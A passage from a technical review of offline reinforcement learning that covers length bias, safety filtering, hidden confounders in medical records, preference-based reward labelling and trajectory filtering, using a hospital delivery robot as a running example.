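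Expert data have this bias because, if the optimal policy produced every record, an agent can stay inside the data only by acting optimally. Mediocre data can have it too, if people cut bad runs short so that the longer runs are better. This *length bias* is common. Li, Misra and colleagues point out in *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, an online summary of the work, that people collecting data have limited time, so they stop and reset a robot that is clearly making no progress.

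A small grid world demonstrates length bias. An agent has 20 steps to reach a key while avoiding lava. It receives 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action. The dataset holds 100 identical perfect runs and 400 identical runs that end as soon as the agent touches lava. Behaviour cloning copies the more common runs, enters the lava and scores −1.19. A pessimistic method scores 0.92, the best possible, whether it is trained with true, zero, random or negated rewards. This happens because the lava runs stop with nothing recorded afterwards, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there, within the recorded data, until time runs out.

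### Sixteen thousand agents

Shin and colleagues had already noticed that constant rewards often suffice on standard benchmarks. To find out how far this holds and why, Li and colleagues used five methods to train about 16,000 agents, most of them on 30 datasets from simulated robots. The table gives results for ATAC, one of the methods the proof covers. Random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The hopper has one leg, the walker has two, and the half-cheetah is a runner. Replay data contain the behaviour of many policies, recorded while a robot was still learning.

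| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, partly trained | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Hopper, mixed replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, partly trained | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
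| Half-cheetah, partly trained and expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The hopper and walker simulations end a run when the robot falls, so long runs tend to be good ones. The recorded runs of the partly trained hopper averaged 457 of a possible 1,000 steps. ATAC was trained on these runs with negated rewards, which punish the robot for staying upright, yet its policy lasted 998 steps.

Half-cheetah runs always last 1,000 steps, so their length carries no information. On the partly trained data, policies trained with wrong labels did little more than imitate the recorded behaviour. On the mixture of partly trained and expert runs, they scored well below the recorded average, because the data include both good and bad runs and only correct labels distinguish them. The replay data have a similar problem. On the hopper, policies trained with wrong labels still outscored the recorded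 behaviour, but negated rewards led to less than half the score achieved with true ones.

The effect of the reward labels depends on the learning method as well as the data. Conservative Q-learning, which the proof does not cover, scored 81.4 on data from the partly trained walker with true rewards but only 2.0 with zero rewards. The Decision Transformer scored between 75 and 77 whatever the labels, perhaps because it does not explicitly maximise return.

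These results make wrong labels look somewhat less harmful than they would be in practice. For every method except the Decision Transformer, Li and colleagues tuned the settings that control pessimism separately for each dataset and each kind of label, keeping whichever values scored best on the true reward in the simulator. A hospital with wrong labels couldn't tune this way because it wouldn't have the true reward.

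They also deleted the moment of each fall before training on wrong labels. A record marked as final is treated as a state that lasts for ever, so if the falls were left in, a robot could stay inside the data by lying on the ground. On hopper data from random behaviour, this deletion alone raised ATAC's score with true rewards from 5.6 to 18.8. ATAC scored between 18.4 and 30.5 with wrong labels on that dataset, so the deletion accounts for much of their apparent advantage.

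End markers can also help a policy learn the task. In 15 tasks with a simulated robot arm, Li and colleagues stopped each recording when the arm succeeded and marked that state as final, while failed runs continued to a time limit. After training on negated rewards, ATAC's policy inserted a peg 92 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for a behaviour clone. In the original version of these tasks, every run lasts 500 steps and has no such marker, and Li and colleagues say that the data have no positive bias in general. A curator should therefore put end markers only on states where it would be fine for the robot to remain.

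### Training only on records without harm

The theorem implies that if the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, the learned policy will rarely reach an unsafe state, whatever the reward labels are. The behaviour policy need not have been safe, as long as recording stopped before it reached an unsafe state.

Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from the collection by Liu and colleagues, which records harm as a cost, separately from reward. They deleted every transition with a non-zero cost, which is cruder than filtering whole trajectories, and then trained two ordinary methods that don't use cost data. One of these, ATAC, kept the average cost within the limit of 34.29 per run on nine of the 16 tasks. The best specialised method for each task, trained on all the data, met the limit on seven.

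The approach failed badly on the four circle tasks, where ATAC's policies incurred between 2.8 and 6.0 times the permitted cost. Li and colleagues suspect that these datasets are hard, since other methods struggled too. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the best specialised methods did much better on all four, at 0.7 to 2.5 times the limit. The recorded runs may also have become unsafe so often that deleting those moments left fragments no safe policy could join up, though the experiment didn't test this.

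Even the policies that passed caused some harm, accumulating roughly 17 to 34 units of cost per run on the nine successful tasks, although their training data contained none. Removing the harmful records lowers the risk, but the hospital would still need to measure near-collisions afterwards.

### An audit with deliberately wrong labels

These experiments suggest a way to audit a dataset. The curator makes three copies of it, with zero, random and negated rewards, trains a policy on each with the intended method, and measures all three policies by the true standard. Li and colleagues then estimate the positive data bias as

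J* / (J* − the worst of the three scores)

where J* is an estimate of the best achievable score. If J* is 100 and the three policies score 80, 75 and 60, the estimate is 100 / (100 − 60) = 2.5. A worst score of 0 would give 1, and a worst score of 95 would give 20. If the worst policy matches or beats J*, the estimate is infinite. Taking J* as 100, the scores in the table give about 12 for the partly trained hopper and 1.7 for the half-cheetah mixture.

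The estimate depends on both the dataset and the method. For the partly trained walker, it is about 3.7 with ATAC and about 1 with conservative Q-learning. It also covers only three kinds of wrong labels. A subtler error, such as a sensor that misses near-collisions with children, might do more damage than random labels.

Measuring the policies by the true standard is easy in a simulator but hard on a hospital ward. The zero-reward copy is useful even without a reliable score. Its rewards are all zero, so any route or habit that the resulting policy tends towards must come from the records and the training method. Staff can watch the policy in simulation and say whether they approve of its behaviour.

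A high estimate can be a problem because it means the labels have little influence on the policy. If a hospital later changes its mind about what it wants, relabelling the old data may achieve very little.

### Broad data or narrow data

A curator therefore has to choose how broad the data should be. Training on narrow data from careful operators can work even with poor labels, but it limits how good the policy can become. Broader data allow a better policy, but they also give it more ways to behave badly while staying within the recorded behaviour, and only good labels can rule those out.

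The usual advice is to collect data that covers a broad range of states. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) compared datasets made by adding different amounts of random noise to expert policies' actions. Performance generally improved as the data covered more states, even though the recorded actions got worse. The paper recommends prioritising coverage over the quality of the actions, particularly around the states the best policy would visit.

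A more recent test shows how much that advice depends on the labels. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) trained policies to schedule factory jobs on machines. Every schedule for a given set of jobs takes the same number of decisions, so the data have no length bias, and the reward measures exactly how much each decision delays completion. They compared data from simple scheduling rules, a genetic algorithm (a much stronger search method) and random choices.

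Policies trained on the random data worked best. They produced schedules 10.7 per cent longer than the best known, compared with 13.1 per cent for policies trained on the genetic algorithm's data, although the genetic algorithm's own schedules were far better. Across the datasets the team compared, broader coverage correlated almost perfectly with better policies (a rank correlation of −0.95 between coverage and excess length), while the average quality of the recorded schedules made no clear difference.

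They then corrupted the labels in a smaller experiment by replacing every negative reward with −1, so a slight delay received the same penalty as a long one.

| Source of data | Excess length, exact rewards | Excess length, flattened rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 11.9% | 19.8% |
| Genetic algorithm | 11.9% | 17.6% |
| Random choices | 11.6% | 20.5% |

The random data went from slightly the best to the worst. This reversal fits the theory, but it is only suggestive because the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

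Van Remmerden and colleagues also gave each recording a 10 per cent chance of ending at every step. This roughly doubled or tripled the excess length for every source, to between 27 and 39 per cent. Cutting recordings short is useful when done in response to bad behaviour, but doing it at random just throws away data.

A hospital can make different choices for different aspects of the robot's behaviour. It can count deliveries reliably, so it can record many different routes and loading orders. It probably can't measure how much the robot frightens patients, so in that respect it should record only behaviour it would be content to see repeated.

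### When the records favour the wrong behaviour

Length bias can also favour behaviour the hospital doesn't want. Suppose the supervisor ends any run that falls ten minutes behind schedule. When a patient with a walking frame blocks the corridor, a robot that waits falls behind and its recording stops, while a robot that squeezes past finishes its run. The labels correctly subtract 3 points for squeezing past, but pessimism assigns −20 to the point where the waiting robot's recording ends. If we ignore deliveries, the policy will squeeze past unless the penalty for doing so is more than 20 points.

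Correct labels don't help here because the records contain no complete run of the best behaviour, which breaks the theorem's first assumption. Letting late runs finish fixes this, as does marking them as ordinary endings so that pessimism adds no penalty. Li and colleagues warn that social prejudice in recorded decisions causes the same problem. If one group is consistently treated worse in the data, a pessimistic policy will tend to reproduce that treatment, and new reward labels will not easily correct it.

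### Facts that nobody recorded

Physicians often act on factors that medical records leave out, such as how ill a patient looks. If a missing factor also affects the outcome, it is a *hidden confounder* and can make a harmful treatment look helpful. Pessimism about missing actions does not address this problem.

In this invented example, 2,000 patients received either light or intensive support, and the figures show how many survived.

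| | Light support | Intensive support |
|---|---|---|
| Looked well | 585 of 900 (65%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Looked ill | 15 of 100 (15%) | 315 of 900 (35%) |
| All patients | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

Intensive support is better for both groups, but physicians gave it mostly to patients who looked ill, so light support has the higher overall survival rate. If nobody wrote down how the patients looked, the log contains only the bottom row, and a policy trained on it will choose light support for everyone. Survival would be 40 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if everyone received intensive support. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that selecting the records with a given action also changes the mix of unrecorded facts among them.

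The bottom row could look the same if the patients' appearance had been irrelevant and light support really were better. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) show in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* that this ambiguity remains even with unlimited data of the same kind. Ordinary pessimism does not detect this ambiguity either, because both treatments appear in the log a thousand times.

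Their remedy is to train several models that each assume a different hidden factor but all fit the log. Training then lowers the value of an action where the models' estimates of it differ. They report better policies on a sepsis benchmark and on real health records. The method steers a policy away from ambiguous actions, but it doesn't identify which model is true. In the example, the two explanations differ equally on the value of both treatments, so the penalty would lower both values equally and light support would still be rated higher.

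Recent medical studies have found this kind of error in practice. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) traces one case to palliative care. Clinicians withdraw support from some dying patients to keep them comfortable, and policies trained on the records learned to reduce support when guidelines call for more. Scoring policies by their agreement with past clinicians doesn't reveal this mistake, because the clinicians did reduce support.

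Reward labels can carry the same distortion. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) uses a registry of 129,000 stroke patients to examine treatments for preventing blood clots. Doctors choose treatments partly by prognosis, which also affects the outcome used as the reward. The study therefore removes the part of each outcome that prognosis predicts and evaluates the policy again. If the policy's advantage disappears, it probably came from treating patients who were going to do well anyway. The paper presents this as a stress test, not an estimate of the treatments' effects.

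### What to check in a log

The curator should first find out who or what produced each record. Poor labels may be acceptable in a log from one careful team, but a log that mixes several teams and software versions needs better ones. The curator should also ask the people involved what they could see that the sensors didn't capture, and add those facts where possible. It also helps to count how often each action appears. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* cites medical data in which the most common action outnumbered the rarest by up to 6,400 to 1, which leaves very little evidence about the rarest action.

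Every recording also needs a label for why it ended, such as success, a time limit, a safety stop or a flat battery. Plotting each run's length against its quality, as Li and colleagues did for their benchmarks, shows whether early endings follow bad behaviour. The late runs with the walking frame would stand out as short recordings of considerate driving.

People and situations that never appear in the log are the hardest to find. To identify them, the curator can list wards, shifts and patient groups without looking at the log, then compare the list with it. Some gaps are deliberate, like the missing high-speed turns at blind corners. But if the log contains no wheelchair users, the data has no examples of any action near a wheelchair. Pessimism then assigns low values to all of these actions, including stopping, and provides no reason to choose the safe one.

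## Labelling recorded behaviour with rewards and human judgements

A log that mixes good and bad runs needs labels that distinguish them. A person has to watch the recordings and judge anything the hospital's sensors can't count. Nobody can score a million time steps by hand, so the usual method is to collect a few hundred simple judgements and train a network on them to label the rest of the log.

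### From two clips to a reward for every record

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) describes a procedure called OPRL. A program draws two short segments from a log of recorded behaviour and replays them to a rater, who picks the better one. Once there are enough answers, the curator trains a reward model on the preference pairs, uses it to assign a reward to every record in the log (including those no rater saw), and trains a policy on the relabelled log with any offline method. The robot doesn't move during this process, because the raters judge only what is already in the log.

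The Bradley–Terry formula connects the answers to the rewards. If R(σ) is the sum of the model's rewards over a segment σ, then

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = exp R(σ₁) / (exp R(σ₁) + exp R(σ₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(σ₂) − R(σ₁)))

When two clips have equal reward sums, the formula gives a rater a 50 per cent chance of picking either one. The chance of picking the clip with the higher sum is 73 per cent for a difference of 1, 88 per cent for 2 and 95 per cent for 3. The formula therefore allows for mistakes. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual answers as probable as possible, so the size of a learned difference depends on how often raters disagree. If they always pick the same clip, the best-fitting difference is infinite, and the difference the network learns depends on when training stops.

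Raters judge whole segments, but offline training needs a reward for each step. A single comparison can't show which step decided the rater's choice, so the network has to infer this from many overlapping comparisons. For example, if raters keep preferring a wide variety of other clips to those in which the robot reverses out of a lift, the reversing steps end up with low rewards.

Relabelling can teach a task that nobody performed. In one of Shin and colleagues' tests, the log held only trips between random points in an open maze. One author compared clips and preferred anticlockwise movement, and the learned policy circled the maze repeatedly, although no recording showed a complete lap. In another test, the log held 1,000 random runs of a cart with a hinged pole. The recorded runs kept the pole balanced and the cart in view for an average of 23 out of 200 steps, while a policy trained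 on preferences managed 111. Both logs were broad enough for offline training to combine fragments of different runs, but no labels could have produced an anticlockwise lap if the log had held only clockwise movement.

### What two comparisons teach the robot

Suppose the hospital's reward model has only one thing to learn, the price λ of a near-collision:

score = return − λ × cost

A rater compares trajectories A and C and prefers C, so 8 − λ is greater than 10 − 5λ, and λ is above 0.5. The rater then prefers B to D, so 9 − 4λ is greater than 7 − 2λ, and λ is below 1. At the midpoint of this range, 0.75, C scores 7.25, A 6.25, B 6 and D 5.5. C leads A by 1, so the model predicts that a rater would choose C over A 73 per cent of the time.

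The model ranks run B above run D, even though B has four near-collisions, twice the cost limit, while D has two and is within the limit. The rater made no mistake, since someone asked which run was better may well accept two more near-collisions for two more deliveries. The model learned this trade-off from the comparisons, in which nobody asked the rater about the limit.

A rater who did have the limit in mind would not fix this. That rater would prefer H, with one delivery and no near-collisions, to B, which requires λ to be above 2. The same rater would prefer C to E, because both are within the limit and C makes more deliveries, and that requires λ to be below 2. No price fits both answers. A bigger network has the same trouble if it scores each step separately and adds up the results, because whether a near-collision breaks the limit depends on how many came before it. (Adding a running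 count to the state would help.)

*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* argues that AI systems in general need some non-negotiable constraints. Asking a separate question about safety is the obvious way to collect labels for these constraints, and it worked well in Lin and Brown's simulations. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) tried something similar with real people in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, except that their safety question needs only a yes or no.

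Raters watched pairs of clips from a driving simulator, in which a car crossed an intersection or made a U-turn. In separate passes, they chose the clip in which the car did the task better, marked each clip as safe or unsafe, and chose the better clip overall. Other people then judged the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each drive.

| Method | Safe drives | Task quality (first row = 1) |
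|---|---|---|
| Task comparisons plus safety labels | 85% | 1.00 |
| Overall comparisons only | 77% | 0.91 |
| Learned reward model and cost model | 63% | 0.87 |

The evaluation used ten drives per method, repeated over three training runs, so the gap between 85 and 77 per cent is a difference of only a few drives. The last row shows a rival approach that first fits models of reward and cost, then trains under a cost limit. Gong and colleagues blame its weaker results on small errors in the two models, which add up over a long run.

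PreSA trains the policy directly. It treats the policy as a classifier of clips, which should make safe clips more probable under the policy and unsafe clips less probable. Training fits the policy to the task comparisons while requiring it to classify clips correctly with an average probability of at least δ, set to 0.9 or 0.95. On one simulated task, lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.55 raised the cost from 0.09 times the limit to 1.94 times the limit.

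PreSA stayed within the cost limit on 31 of the 38 simulated tasks that Liu, Guo and colleagues assembled. Cloning only the safe trajectories, with access to the true costs, also did so on 31, and the approach with two learned models did so on about a dozen. On two tasks with speed limits, PreSA incurred four and nearly six times the permitted cost, which raised its average for that family of 21 tasks to 1.23 times the limit. The paper's main results omit both tasks, and the ten tasks shown there average below the limit.

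To judge clips, Gong and colleagues scale the limit for a whole run by the length of the clip. If the hospital cuts each run into four equal clips, a limit of two near-collisions per run becomes half a near-collision per clip, so any clip with a near-collision is unsafe. Run D stays within the limit as a whole, but at least one of its clips now counts as unsafe, so the clip labels are stricter than the original limit.

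When Gong and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the preferred clip was unsafe, the average reward across eight tasks fell from 0.41 to 0.05, and the average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77 times the limit. Even a comparison between two dangerous drives shows which one did the task better, and the safety labels account for the danger.

### Which pairs to ask about

Eight trajectories make 28 pairs, but a real log has millions, and comparing many of them would waste a rater's time. Asking a rater about E and F gives no information about λ, because neither has any near-collisions and E is better whatever the value of λ. If λ is known to be above 0.5, asking about B and D is much more useful, because the answer shows whether λ is above or below 1.

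A program can find such pairs by training several reward models on the same answers from different random starting points. If a fraction p of the models score the first clip higher, their *disagreement* is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when they split evenly and is 0 when they all agree. The program selects the pair with the highest disagreement for a person to judge.

Counting votes can favour comparisons that reveal little. If half the models give the first clip a 51 per cent chance of winning and the other half give it 49 per cent, the votes show maximum disagreement, but the clips are nearly equal and the rater's answer will be close to a coin toss. *Information gain* corrects for this by subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual models from the uncertainty of their average prediction. For the near-tie, this is 1 bit minus almost 1 bit, or about 0. If the two halves had instead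 given 95 and 5 per cent, it would be 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, and the rater's answer would be strong evidence against half the models.

Before they could compare these rules, Shin and colleagues had to find tasks on which the labels mattered. They took 17 standard benchmark tasks, replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average, and trained again. On six tasks, a constant reward did as well as the true one. On six more, the loss was less than a fifth of the gap between the true reward's score and the worst alternative's. This is partly because they used weighted imitation, which turns into behaviour cloning when all the rewards are zero. They could have learned almost nothing about the raters from good results on those 12 tasks. But in the mazes, where the recorded robot wandered between random goals, constant rewards cut the score from 104 to 57 in one and from 135 to 35 in another.

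The remaining five tasks were a fairer test, although a script with access to the true reward supplied the answers. In the table, 100 is the score with the true reward and 0 is the score of a random policy.

| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Larger maze | 72 | 86 | 71 |
| Half-cheetah, random data | 96 | 114 | 101 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 |
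| Kitchen robot | 80 | 105 | 159 |

Choosing pairs by disagreement beat choosing them at random on four of the five tasks. Random pairs clearly did better on the traffic task, although Shin and colleagues conclude that disagreement won on all five. Each score averages only three training runs, and the raw kitchen scores are so low that small changes look large. Shin and colleagues also estimated the models' uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network. This did worse than the ensemble with weighted imitation but better with conservative Q-learning.

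Six volunteers also tried the system, and all of them taught the robot to circle the open maze. In the larger maze, the best score from their answers was 123, compared with 135 for the true reward. Pooling their answers worked better than using most individuals' answers alone.

A question can also be informative about the reward without helping the policy. Two reward models may disagree strongly about the laundry corridor, but if neither would ever send the robot there, settling the argument is pointless. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, therefore train a value function for each reward model and look for disagreement between those. With V₁ and V₂ as two of the value functions, they ask about the pair of trajectories that maximises

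|(V₁(τ₁) − V₂(τ₁)) − (V₁(τ₂) − V₂(τ₂))|

Suppose V₁ gives two trajectories values of 9 and 8, and V₂ gives them 5 and 4. The functions differ by 4 on each trajectory, but the expression is 4 − 4 = 0 because both rate the first trajectory higher by 1. If V₁ gives 9 and 4 while V₂ gives 5 and 8, the expression is 4 − (−4) = 8. The functions now rank the trajectories in opposite orders, so the answer would decide which one the policy should follow.

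OPRIDE also limits the effect of errors in the learned rewards by lowering the discount factor where the value estimates vary most. The best-performing settings lower it to between 0.7 and 0.8. At 0.7, a reward ten steps away keeps only 3 per cent of its value, so an error in that reward hardly affects what the robot does now.

With ten questions per task, OPRIDE averaged 65 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 30 for OPRL with disagreement and 57 for an earlier method that also chooses questions to help find the best policy. On six maze tasks, the averages were 57, 27 and 53, respectively. Much of the gain comes from the choice of questions. When Yang and colleagues kept the discount rule and changed only how the questions were chosen, the averages on seven arm tasks were 58 for random pairs, 57 for reward disagreement and 83 for OPRIDE's rule.

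Their results also show that a reward learned from very few labels can be far worse than none. On a task that required pushing an object past a wall, training with zero rewards scored 82, while training with the rewards OPRL learned from ten questions scored 7. On the plain pushing task, zero rewards scored 58 and OPRL scored 11, while OPRIDE scored only 59. The zero-reward policy from the curator's audit is therefore worth keeping for comparison.

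Asking raters more questions also has limits. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on how far OPRL's policy can fall short of the best one. One part of the bound comes from not knowing how the environment behaves, and it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. The other comes from not knowing the reward, and it shrinks in the same way with the number of questions. Asking four times as many questions therefore halves the second part but leaves the first unchanged. Their own method, Sim-OPRL, shows raters simulated runs from a learned model of the environment, so it can ask about routes a good policy would probably take, even if no single record contains them in full. But raters may then be judging something that couldn't happen, so the method penalises simulated runs that stray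 from the data.

### Scripts and crowds

Most of these experiments used a script as the rater, which looks up the true reward and picks the clip with the higher total. Its labels are therefore free of mistakes caused by fatigue or by misunderstanding the question. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) compared scripts with people on a large scale in *Uni-RLHF*. They paid about 100 crowd workers with no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning to compare clips from 30 tasks, and trained policies on both kinds of label.

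| Tasks | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated running and walking (9) | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Maze navigation (6) | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand (9) | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving, success rate (3) | 70% | 63% | 71% |

The first three rows use the same learning method and the simplest reward model. Crowd labels did slightly worse than scripted labels in all three, but the test favours the scripted labels because they were based on the same reward used to score the policies. The driving result is better evidence, since it is measured by whether the car completed the manoeuvre. There, crowd labels did as well as a hand-built reward with eight terms, and Yuan and colleagues describe the resulting policies as more cautious and law-abiding.

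Crowd labels also led to higher scores than scripted labels in all five Atari games that Yuan and colleagues tested, with 2,000 comparisons for each game. The difference was tiny in three of the games. In Breakout, crowd labels led to 33.5 points and scripted labels to 3.0, while the true reward led to 79.9. Yuan and colleagues suggest that scripted labels did worse because a script counts only the points scored within a clip, while a person can see that the player is about to win or lose.

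The learning method often mattered more than the rater. On the hopper's replay data, conservative Q-learning scored 95 with the true rewards but only 2 with either scripted or crowd labels. A more elaborate reward model, which weighs each moment in the context of the whole clip, raised the score with crowd labels to 53. A different learning method scored 87 with the same crowd labels and the simple reward model. A curator who sees a bad policy should therefore try another learning method before replacing the raters.

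Yuan and colleagues took several steps to improve their crowd labels. They gave workers five examples with explanations, mixed in some clips that experts had already judged, and discarded the labels of anyone who did badly on those clips. They also rewrote the instructions when they saw recurring mistakes. In a trial on a left-turn driving task, each step improved accuracy, and the final labels agreed with the experts' 98 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement is automatic, since the filter removes people who disagree with the experts. The filter works well for mistakes, such as missing a red light, but it also discards the labels of workers who understood the clip and wanted something else, so the hospital should use it only on questions that have a right answer.

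Yuan and colleagues' software can also collect answers about several qualities of each pair of clips. For a simulated walker, they asked separately about speed, stride, favoured leg, torso height and how human it looked. The resulting policy took a target for each quality as input, so an operator could make the walker speed up or crouch while the policy was running. Because the labels don't fix the trade-off between these qualities, the hospital could choose a different speed later without asking its raters again.

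### Labels without a rater

Another way to get comparisons is to assume which behaviour is better. *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a game-playing program that scores well but doesn't play like a person. Its method, ALIGN-GAP, pairs clips of human play with clips of the program's play and always labels the human clip as better. The method needs only ten recorded episodes of the style it is meant to capture.

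When trained directly on the resulting reward model, the program tended to lose all ability to play. ALIGN-GAP adjusts the learned reward by subtracting what the original program's actions would have earned in the same situations, so that only new human-like behaviour is rewarded. It also shifts gradually from the game's own reward to the learned one. In one running task, the target style earned 105 points in the game. The program trained directly on the reward model ended up 105 points short of that, while the one trained with ALIGN-GAP ended up 1 point short. ALIGN-GAP came closest to the target style in 10 of 12 such tasks.

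The method is only partly offline, because the program keeps practising in the game after the reward model is trained. None of the data came from people. The "human" runs in these tasks came from programs trained on differently weighted rewards, and the Atari data came from stored replays of game-playing programs, which clustering software had sorted into styles. The experiments therefore show that ten episodes can capture a program's style, but leave open whether ten are enough to capture a person's.

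Assigning this label also makes a strong assumption about values, that whatever distinguishes people from the program is good. If the hospital's porters brake late and its software brakes smoothly, a reward model trained this way will penalise smooth braking. The method therefore still faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling goals from mistakes.

Language models can also supply the examples. In *Inference-Time Value Alignment in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mustafa and colleagues had the language model gpt-oss play text adventures from a benchmark that counts both points and moral violations, such as killing, manipulation and spying. They used one prompt to request only reward and another to request only moral behaviour, then trained a separate policy on each kind of play. These are the results for one game, in which the player is an undercover agent.

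| Player | Points | Violations | Harm to others' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, ordinary prompt | 26.6 | 107 | 121 |
| gpt-oss, moral prompt | 24.9 | 91 | 77 |
| Offline policy, reward only | 27.4 | 106 | 122 |
| Offline policy, ethics only | 18.0 | 84 | 91 |

The two offline policies clearly learned different things without any human labels. But the ethics policy scored a third fewer points and committed only a fifth fewer violations, whereas prompting gpt-oss to be moral cut its violations by 15 per cent and its points by 6 per cent. The labels also depend on gpt-oss's standard of moral play, so if it doesn't label some kind of manipulation as wrong, nothing else in the data will correct that.

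An operator can blend the two policies while the system is running by giving the reward policy a weight of w and the ethics policy a weight of 1 − w. This is flexible, but it brings back the trade-off between reward and ethics. Suppose the reward policy assigns an 80 per cent probability to killing a guard and the ethics policy assigns zero. With w at 0.25, the blended policy kills the guard 20 per cent of the time.

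### When people don't answer as the formula assumes

The Bradley–Terry formula can tolerate a fair number of random mistakes. Gong and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes by flipping some of the labels on four simulated tasks. When they flipped 30 per cent of the safety labels, two of the four policies exceeded the cost limit, by 41 and 49 per cent. When they flipped 30 per cent of the task comparisons instead, all four stayed within the limit, but the reward on one task fell from 0.54 to 0.18. Each kind of mistake mostly harmed what its labels measured, either safety or task performance. This is another advantage of separate questions, because the hospital can assign its most careful raters to the safety labels.

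Several methods reduce mistakes. Yuan and colleagues let raters call two clips equal, then train the model to give each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. Yang and colleagues describe LiRE, which has raters build ranked lists that yield more information than isolated pairs, and CLARIFY, which learns to represent clips in a way that helps it avoid ambiguous questions.

Systematic mismatches are harder to correct because collecting more answers doesn't average them out. The standard formula assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. Suppose one clip starts with the robot just outside a ward, where it hesitates before delivering the medicine, for a reward of 1. In the other, the robot sets off from the pharmacy and drives perfectly, but the clip ends before it arrives, for a reward of 0. The formula gives the first clip a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, but many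 people would choose the second because the robot drove better. A reward model fitted to their answers would assign more reward to approaching a ward than to arriving, and a policy could exploit that by approaching forever.

An alternative formula assumes that people compare *regret*, which is how far the actions in a clip fell short of the best ones available. The robot that dithered has some regret, and the one that drove perfectly has none. In the formula, this means replacing each step's reward with its advantage under the best policy. Contrastive preference learning, the method on which PreSA builds, uses a convenient fact about that advantage. If training penalises departures from a reference policy, then

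advantage of action a in state s = α · ln(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

where π is the best policy, π_ref is the reference policy and α is the strength of the penalty. The right-hand side contains only policies, so training can adjust π until it explains the raters' answers, with no reward model in between. This removes one source of error, but it also removes something useful. A reward model leaves a number on every record, which a curator can inspect for oddities, such as high rewards for circling outside a ward. (Even a reward model that predicts raters' answers accurately can produce a bad policy, so this inspection is no substitute for testing the policy.)

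These experiments give little evidence that regret describes human preferences better than summed rewards do. Gong and colleagues adopt the regret formula, but they generated the comparisons for their 38 simulated tasks from summed rewards, arguing that both formulas lead to the same best policy when rewards are frequent. Those tasks therefore can't show which formula fits human raters. The driving test used human answers, but the methods it compared differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the formula.

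## Filtering and reweighting trajectories

With labels, a curator can decide which records to train on and how much weight to give each one. The simplest rule is to keep the trajectories with the highest return. In the hospital's log, the top quarter by return is A and B, which had five and four near-collisions, over the limit of two. The full log averages 1.6 near-collisions per run, so a robot that imitated all of it would probably stay within the limit on average, while one that imitated only A and B would have about 4.5 per run.

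Return filtering fails here because the punctual runs are also the reckless ones, and a less strict filter has the same problem. *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode whose average reward per step exceeds the average for the whole dataset. If the hospital's runs all last equally long, this rule keeps the runs with more than 6 deliveries, which are A, B, C and D. These runs average three near-collisions. The rule discards E, which made exactly 6 deliveries and had no near-collisions.

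The rule often does raise return, as intended. Chen and colleagues mixed random, partly trained and expert behaviour from four simulated robots, then tried two versions of the filter with three learning methods. Return rose in 17 of the 24 comparisons. The half-cheetah's return rose every time, in one case from 657 to 7,845. Five of the seven losses came from a four-legged robot, whose return fell by up to 30 per cent.

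Because the threshold is relative, some records will almost always pass it. Chen and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the filter still works when good records are scarce. But a log with only A and B has an average return of 9.5, so the filter would keep A, the more dangerous of the two. A fixed standard such as the cost limit would reject both, and the hospital would learn that the log contains no safe records to imitate.

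### Splitting by the limit before ranking by return

Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, apply the limit first and rank by return afterwards. Their method, TraC, is an earlier relative of PreSA that uses the recorded return and cost of each trajectory instead of human judgements. It sorts the log into a set to imitate and a set to avoid:

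1. Every trajectory over the cost limit goes into the set to avoid.
2. TraC ranks the remaining, safe trajectories by return, and the top x per cent form the set to imitate.
3. The bottom y per cent of the safe trajectories join the set to avoid, and training ignores any in between.

Six of the hospital's runs are safe. With x at 50 and y at 33, the robot should imitate C, D and E and avoid A, B, G and H, while F goes unused. Each run in the set to imitate then gets a weight

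w = δ + (1 − δ) · (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

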